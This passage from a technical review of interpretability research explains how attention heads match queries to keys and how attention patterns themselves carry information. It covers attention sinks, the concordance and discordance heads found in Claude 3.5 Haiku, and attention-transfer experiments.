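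The researchers first tested the method on a task with known answers. A single attention head saw 16 items, each with two hidden labels and one of ten payloads. It also saw a "selector" with the two labels of one item, encoded differently, and had to report that item's payload. The labels were lists of numbers whose length the researchers varied. In heads with 8 or 16 dimensions, the method found the right length for both labels as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them separately. When the researchers swapped the dimensions of both labels between the right item's key and another item's key, all the attention moved to the other item. Swapping the same number of random dimensions usually moved much less attention.

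The toy task also exposed two weaknesses in the method. When the labels were too long to fit side by side, the head packed them into shared dimensions, and the method miscounted them. When there was enough room, the head split each label and handled its numbers independently, although the researchers had defined the label as a single feature. The method finds the concept a researcher asks about, which may not be the unit the head works with.

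Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. For categories, they used 2,000 prompts with lists of items and the three heads that most clearly attended to items of the requested kind. For links between items, they used 3,000 prompts that describe nine objects in nine boxes and ask which box holds, for example, the jam. They isolated order by shuffling the list while keeping the objects and the question fixed, and isolated identity by changing which object the question named.

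| What has to match | Dimensions | Effect of swapping them between two keys |
|---|---|---|
| One category, such as fruits | 1 | With five categories together, much of the attention moved |
| Order of mention | 2 or 3 | Some of the attention moved |
| Identity of the item | 9 or 10 | Some moved, and most moved when order was swapped too |

Random swaps of the same size had far less effect. A key in Llama 3.1-8B has 128 components, and the results suggest that a small part of it can determine much of a match. For order and identity, the number of dimensions levelled off as the number of objects grew, so heads don't need a new dimension for every item.

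The figure for categories is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured one category at a time. If all queries for fruit are nearly the same, or vary independently of the keys in the list, $\Delta C$ is the average query multiplied by the average difference between fruit keys and other keys, and such a product always has rank 1. The result shows that five categories can be told apart in five dimensions, but not that a head needs a separate dimension for each. Lee and colleagues plotted the keys of 13 categories and found related ones near each other, such as countries and cities, or animals and birds, as one would expect if the categories share some dimensions.

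In the heads that link items, part of the score also remained unexplained. One can split a query into the part that lies in the order dimensions, the part in the identity dimensions, and the rest:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

The dot product of each part with a key gives that part's share of the score. If the order and identity dimensions overlap, whichever is removed first gets credit for the overlap. In the example that Lee and colleagues show, identity contributed more than order, but the remaining part also contributed visibly. In the category experiment, too, the swap did not move all the attention, so the heads must have been using something else as well. It could have been another meaningful property that nobody tested, or a position or label without meaning.

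### Methods that do not need a chosen concept

Several groups have tried to derive the features from the model's own activations or weights. An early attempt, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynrow and Sharkey, 2024), trained two auxiliary networks on three layers of GPT-2 small, one for query features and one for key features. It trained them to reproduce the attention patterns rather than the queries and keys, because many differences between low scores disappear in the softmax. It then removed every pair of features that made no difference to the patterns.

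More than 99.9 percent of the about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head could be removed. Much of this reduction came from features that never became active in training. Among combinations of active features, 80 to 90 percent could still be removed. Each layer kept 144 to 270 active query features and 256 to 524 active key features.

Some of the remaining pairs made sense. One query feature was active at months and matched a key feature for numbers, which would help to complete a date. Two query features matched names, one active at prepositions and conjunctions and the other at titles. But many other features and pairs were, in the researchers' words, "extremely opaque". A list of pairs can therefore reproduce a head's behaviour even when many of the pairs are hard to interpret.

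In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found the pairs without running text through the model. They multiplied each feature of one layer by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads and computed the score for every pair. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found some features that direct nearly all of a head's attention to ten or fewer key features, and others that attract attention from many queries. To check this, they removed such features while the model processed text. Removing a feature of the first kind typically affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For the second kind, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

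Liu and Deng also asked whether the features that matter most for matching are the ones with a meaning. In most layers of Gemma 2, features tied to a coherent group of words had lower matching scores than other features. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, features that recognise particular input words could score higher than others. The Gemma result is only weak evidence for the search-key view, because the test of meaning was narrow. A feature for "correct answer" would probably fail it, since correct answers have no particular words in common. Another limitation, which Wynrow and Sharkey had pointed out, is that scores computed from weights alone can be large simply because two features never occur together, so training had no reason to keep them apart.

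A more direct method is to use singular value decomposition to split the QK matrix into independent patterns, like those Sen Sharma and colleagues selected from in the filter heads. Researchers have applied this to image models since at least 2024. In one head of DINO, for example, such a pattern makes the lower part of a car attend to its upper part and wheels. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues use this method to separate position from content. They find that in an image model trained on class labels, a few of each head's 64 patterns account for most of the interaction.

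Singular directions are always at right angles to each other, but a model's features need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some reason to expect a connection between the two. In a toy model, a few patterns accounted for a head's attention only when the features it had learned to detect were present. In Pythia, a family of small language models, attention generally became more concentrated in a few patterns during training.

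Two other methods go beyond single pairs of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) turns pairs into readable rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes some output more or less likely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weight matrices into simple parts, chosen so that any given text needs only a few of them. The model's behaviour must stay intact even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to remove. In a language model with 67 million parameters, one part of the query matrix responds to certain linking verbs such as "is". Together with one part of the key matrix, it detects "it" with such a verb, which helps to distinguish different uses of "it is" and "there is". These parts usually extend over several heads, so looking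 for meaning in one head's keys may reveal only a fragment of the match.

### A quote mark as key, its type as value

All these methods try to interpret a model after it has been trained. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained models to be easier to interpret by forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This sparsity also removes most of the freedom to rewrite queries and keys, because mixing their components would generally make zero weights nonzero. A single component of a key can then have a stable meaning.

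One of their models, trained on Python code, has to close a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. The researchers traced the whole computation:

1. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening quote mark. One is positive for both kinds of quote mark, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
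3. The query at the last token is a positive constant. It matches the key of the quote mark, and the head copies the value, which tells the model which kind to predict.

As a simplified example, suppose the key is 1 at the quote mark and 0 at ten other tokens, and the query is 5. The quote mark then gets 94 percent of the attention, whether it is double or single. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one.

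This head divides the work almost as the search-key view describes. The query contains nothing specific to the text, and the key doesn't specify which kind of quote mark to use. But the key still identifies the token as a quote mark, which is a meaningful category rather than an arbitrary identifier. Both numbers come from the same token, and the less detailed one is enough for the search.

A second circuit in these models works more like an induction head. The models use it to recall whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type, such as "set()". When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name as both query and key and fetches the type through the value. The researchers say they only partly understand this circuit.

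It is uncertain how far such results apply to ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to be as capable as ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, but that this is not true of ordinary models.

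As a first step towards connecting sparse models with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations to and from those of an ordinary model. They changed the activation that represents the type of quote mark in the sparse model from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The test changed only information that the sparse circuit carries in its value vector, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary model's keys identify quote marks the way the sparse model's keys do.

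## Information carried by where a head attends

A head's output is a sum of values, scaled by the attention weights. A change in the weights can therefore give later layers information that none of the values contains.

### Two tokens with fixed values

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens whose values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, never change. In one text the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and in another they are 0.1 and 0.9. Before the output matrix, the head produces

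$$r = 0.9\,v_1 + 0.1\,v_2, \qquad r' = 0.1\,v_1 + 0.9\,v_2$$

and the difference between the two outputs is

$$r' - r = 0.8\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

The values determine the direction of the change, but the match between query and keys determines whether it happens. If $v_1$ makes the answer "Yes" more likely and $v_2$ makes "No" more likely, the same two values can lead to either answer, and someone who knew both values but not the scores could not tell which. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 mean that the first token's score is higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so reversing the weights requires the second token's score to be higher by 2.2 instead.

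With $n$ tokens, the weights sum to 1, so $n-1$ of them are free for each query:

$$r = v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} a_j\,(v_j - v_1)$$

In a long text, a single query cannot set all the attention weights independently. It has only $d$ components, so if $d = 64$ and the text has 1,000 tokens, it can independently adjust at most 64 of the 999 differences between scores. Still, when a head puts nearly all its attention on one of 1,000 tokens, which token it attends to can carry up to $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits, provided that the tokens' values differ enough for later layers to distinguish them.

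### How Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement

Kamath and colleagues found a trained model that uses its attention weights in this way. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow and told it to answer yes or no. Haiku answered "Yes", and when the question said "red" instead, it answered "No". They found no clear evidence that Haiku does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and then comparing this with the color in the question.

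The answers traced back to two features. In the yellow prompt, a feature for plausible properties of things led to "Yes". In the red prompt, a feature for discordant statements led to "No". Both features received strong input from the token "banana", much of it generic, such as features for nouns. This input did not explain the different answers, but the heads that carried it differed between the two prompts.

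The researchers call the two groups "concordance heads" and "discordance heads". Both compare the color, on the query side, with "banana", on the key side:

| Heads | "Yellow" and "banana" | "Red" and "banana" | What the heads write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Plausible property |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Discordant statement |

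The verdict can't be in the values at "banana", because the color comes later in the sentence and so the keys and values at "banana" are identical in both prompts. Only the query and the resulting attention weights can change what these heads take from "banana".

For example, let $p$ be what a concordance head writes when it attends fully to "banana", and $c$ what a discordance head writes. Suppose that for yellow, the concordance head gives "banana" a weight of 0.8 and the discordance head gives it 0.1. Together they contribute $0.8p + 0.1c$. If the weights are reversed for red, they contribute $0.1p + 0.8c$. These weights are invented, but they show how two fixed vectors can convey the result of a comparison.

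To test this account, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input of both groups of heads in the yellow prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even when the intervention was moderate. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer, and scaling several heads together strengthened the effect.

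Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention on the concordance heads than the opposite change took on the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if every check passes. One clear mismatch may then be enough to reject it, just as people can dismiss 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product because the number is far too large and also odd.

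The same heads appear to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", the query side has features for numbers that differ by 5. These match the "5" in the concordance heads and the "6" in the discordance heads. The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum. It seems to detect that 18 and 23 differ by 5, then check whether the number being added is 5.

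The QK matrices also tend to give pairs of features positive scores in the concordance heads and negative scores in the discordance heads. It is less clear which kinds of property the heads can check, and which information at "banana" their OV matrices turn into a verdict. The evidence that the heads cause the answer is stronger in the banana case than in the arithmetic case, which the researchers tested only by observing attention and splitting scores into feature pairs.

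### Attending to a token with nothing to fetch

A concordance head that finds no match still has to put its attention somewhere, because its weights sum to 1. In many heads, most of the attention then goes to an attention sink, a token that contributes little to the output. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker in a typical prompt.

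One head in Gemma 7B makes tokens attend to a preceding apostrophe. When there is no apostrophe, they attend to the beginning-of-sequence marker instead. In one example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream when there is a preceding apostrophe and almost nothing when there isn't.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the general reason. The length of a head's weighted sum can be no greater than the weighted sum of the values' lengths:

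$$|r_i| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,|v_j|$$

An attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length only 0.09. Measuring the length of $W_{OV}x_j$ is safer, because rewriting a head can change the lengths of its value vectors.

The sink's key lets a head fetch nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by giving the heads of small language models an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so there was nothing to retrieve from it. This key took over as the sink. The study also found that sinks hardly depend on the text. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads had a sink at the first token in natural text, and 91 percent did in random tokens.

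*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the first token gets such a key in Llama and Qwen models. An early layer adds extremely large numbers to a few components of the token's residual vector. After normalization, these components dominate, and almost everything specific to the token disappears. The resulting keys are nearly the same in every prompt and usually vary in only one or two dimensions. They carry almost no information about their own token, which the strong form of the search-key view claims is true of all keys. But they set the score that a real match has to beat, so they are useful only if other keys differ in ways that matter.

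To study what sinks depend on, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Increasing the size of each head's queries and keys from 8 to 128 components raised the share of heads with sinks from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. They think larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. When they added gates that could scale down attention's output depending on the current token, sinks became far rarer, with little effect on how well the model predicted text. This is consistent with sinks mainly serving to switch heads off.

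*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a head with softmax needs a sink for some tasks. In the task Ran-Milo analyzes, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The values of ordinary tokens cannot be zero, because the head needs them for the average. So wherever the output should be zero, a single-layer model has to put nearly all its attention on the first token, which has no content. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do this at some position. Replacing softmax with a function that lets all the weights be zero removes the need for a sink, which Ran-Milo's experiments confirmed.

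A sink also lets a head vary the strength of its message. If $v_1$ in the two-token example is zero, the output is $a_2 v_2$, so raising $a_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the same message nine times as strong. In principle, this could convey a count. Suppose a sink with a value of zero and every matching token get the same score, and other tokens get almost no attention. One match then receives a total weight of 1/2, two receive 2/3, and three receive 3/4. If all the matches have the same value, the output grows with their number, whereas without the sink it would stay the same.

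Some sinks do carry information, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that influences what the model generates. One therefore has to check what a head writes from a sink before dismissing the attention the sink receives.

Sinks also bear on a long-running debate about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Critics point out that very different weights can lead to the same prediction, while defenders reply that a pattern can still be one valid explanation among several. Sinks show at least that a head can give a token a high weight without moving much information from it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) therefore excludes sinks when it measures where the heads of Mistral-7B attend, and counts the attention that sinks receive as each head's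 "rate of abstention".

### Moving patterns and values separately

If attention patterns carry information of their own, moving a pattern from one run to another should change the model's answer even when the values stay the same. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using transformers that apply the same layers several times. Some of these models followed arrows through a small graph. They trained an extra linear layer that changed the residual vectors before the next pass, so that the model would advance either one or two steps. They then ran a model both ways on the same graph and swapped its second layer's attention patterns between the runs, while each run kept its own values.

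They also tested Ouro-2.6B, a language model that works in repeated passes. It read sentences about a letter that people hand to one another, and had to say who held it after eight transfers. Ouro could do this only with the help of an extra linear layer. The researchers took the patterns of 16 heads from runs with that layer and inserted them into runs without it:

| Run that received the patterns | Answer counted | Before | After |
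|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model set to advance one step | Two steps ahead | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Graph model set to advance two steps | One step ahead | 0.5% | 78.5% |
| Ouro without the extra layer | Right person | 0% | 96.9% |

Moving only the values of the Ouro heads left accuracy at zero. Patterns from an unrelated graph also failed, so the improvement came from the specific places the heads attended to. However, these tasks favor patterns, because both runs read the same text and the model had to choose the right record to look up. The result therefore shows that attention patterns can carry the decisive information, but not that they usually do.

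Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, separated the two in a more ordinary setting. They gave language models several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new item. Certain heads combine the examples into a "function vector", which can make the model perform the task when added to a prompt that has no examples. This vector can work better when later examples are able to draw on earlier ones. To find out why, the researchers ran each prompt with and without attention between the examples, and combined the queries and keys from one run with the values from the other. Let $F(\text{QK}, \text{V})$ be the accuracy that the resulting vector achieves, with 1 for activations from the normal run and 0 for those from the run in which the examples were isolated. The effect of the queries and keys is then

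$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big)$$

This averages the gain from the normal queries and keys over both kinds of values. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, this average was usually larger and more consistently positive than the corresponding effect of the values, which ranged from helpful to harmful.

Some examples of a task are ambiguous. If the task is to put verbs into the past tense, the pair "cut" and "cut" could also mean that the model should repeat the word, whereas "sing" and "sang" could not. In one task with ambiguous examples, the share of attention on the unambiguous ones rose from 32 to 61 percent when the examples could draw on each other. Giving the ambiguous examples keys from unambiguous ones removed this preference, even though the query stayed the same. The keys must therefore reflect how informative an example is, which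 is a property of the word pair rather than of either word alone.

Removing or replacing a head's whole output doesn't show whether the information in it came from the attention pattern or the values. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the small language model Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols of two kinds. They swapped the counts of the two kinds from 50 and 150 to 150 and 50, and measured how far the model's preference between two answer words shifted. Removing the outputs of 1 to 12 heads, depending on the order of the symbols, eliminated 65.5 to 91.6 percent of the shift. These heads evidently pass on information about the counts, which could come from their attention weights, as in the example with the sink, or from values in which earlier layers had already recorded it.

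Experiments with image models go further and train a new model around patterns from an old one. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, started with a model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. They copied its attention patterns for each image into an untrained model, which then had to learn everything else, including its values, from labeled pictures. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the accuracies were as follows:

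| What the new model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0% |
| Attention patterns | 85.1% |
| Queries only | 85.6% |
| Keys only | 84.4% |
| Values only | 84.4% |
| All weights, then further training | 85.7% |

The old model's attention patterns gave the new model most of the benefit of the old model's training, without any of its values. The patterns contain a lot of information, about 10 million numbers per image, and can show which parts of a picture belong together. But the old model's values also helped when the new model had to learn its own queries and keys, so the experiment does not show that knowledge is only in the patterns.

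The result also depends on the model. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 models from 11 families. Transferred patterns helped in seven families, but in the other four, including CLIP and DINOv2, the new model did worse than one trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Adding the old model's special components to the new one, without their trained weights, reversed the failure in all four. A pattern is therefore useful only if the rest of the model can learn to work with it. In a small model called DeiT, where transferring patterns helped, it raised accuracy from 63.1 to 75.3 percent, but transferring only the values raised it to 78.4 percent.

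### Does a pattern only select?

A defender of the search-key view could reply that an attention pattern only selects among contents that the values already offer. Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments supports this. In the first of two graphs, the model starts at C and an arrow leads from C to D, so the normal answer is D. In the second, it starts at A and arrows lead from A to B and from C to E, so the normal answer is B. If the attention pattern carried the content "D", moving it from the first run to the second should produce the answer D. If it carried only the instruction to look at C, the answer should be E, because C leads to E in the second graph.

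| Moved from the first run to the second | Expected answer | Graph models | Ouro, with an equivalent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole output of the heads | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

So the attention pattern determined which positions the head read from, and the content it read there came from the second run's own values. The algebra supports the same conclusion, because a head's weighted sum is always a weighted average of the available values. If those values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), no choice of weights can produce (1, 1).

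The reply is therefore correct about where the contents come from, but selecting one of them can still convey information. The colors of a traffic light are fixed in advance, and a driver still learns from the light whether to stop. Similarly, Haiku's heads have two fixed messages at "banana", and the choice between them indicates to later layers whether the color fits.

The defender could add that the color was already present at the searching token, so the head has only fetched something about the banana. But whether the statement is true depends on how the color and the banana relate, and the heads compute that relation when they compare the query with the key. The values then bring the result into the residual stream, although the values at "banana" are the same whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".
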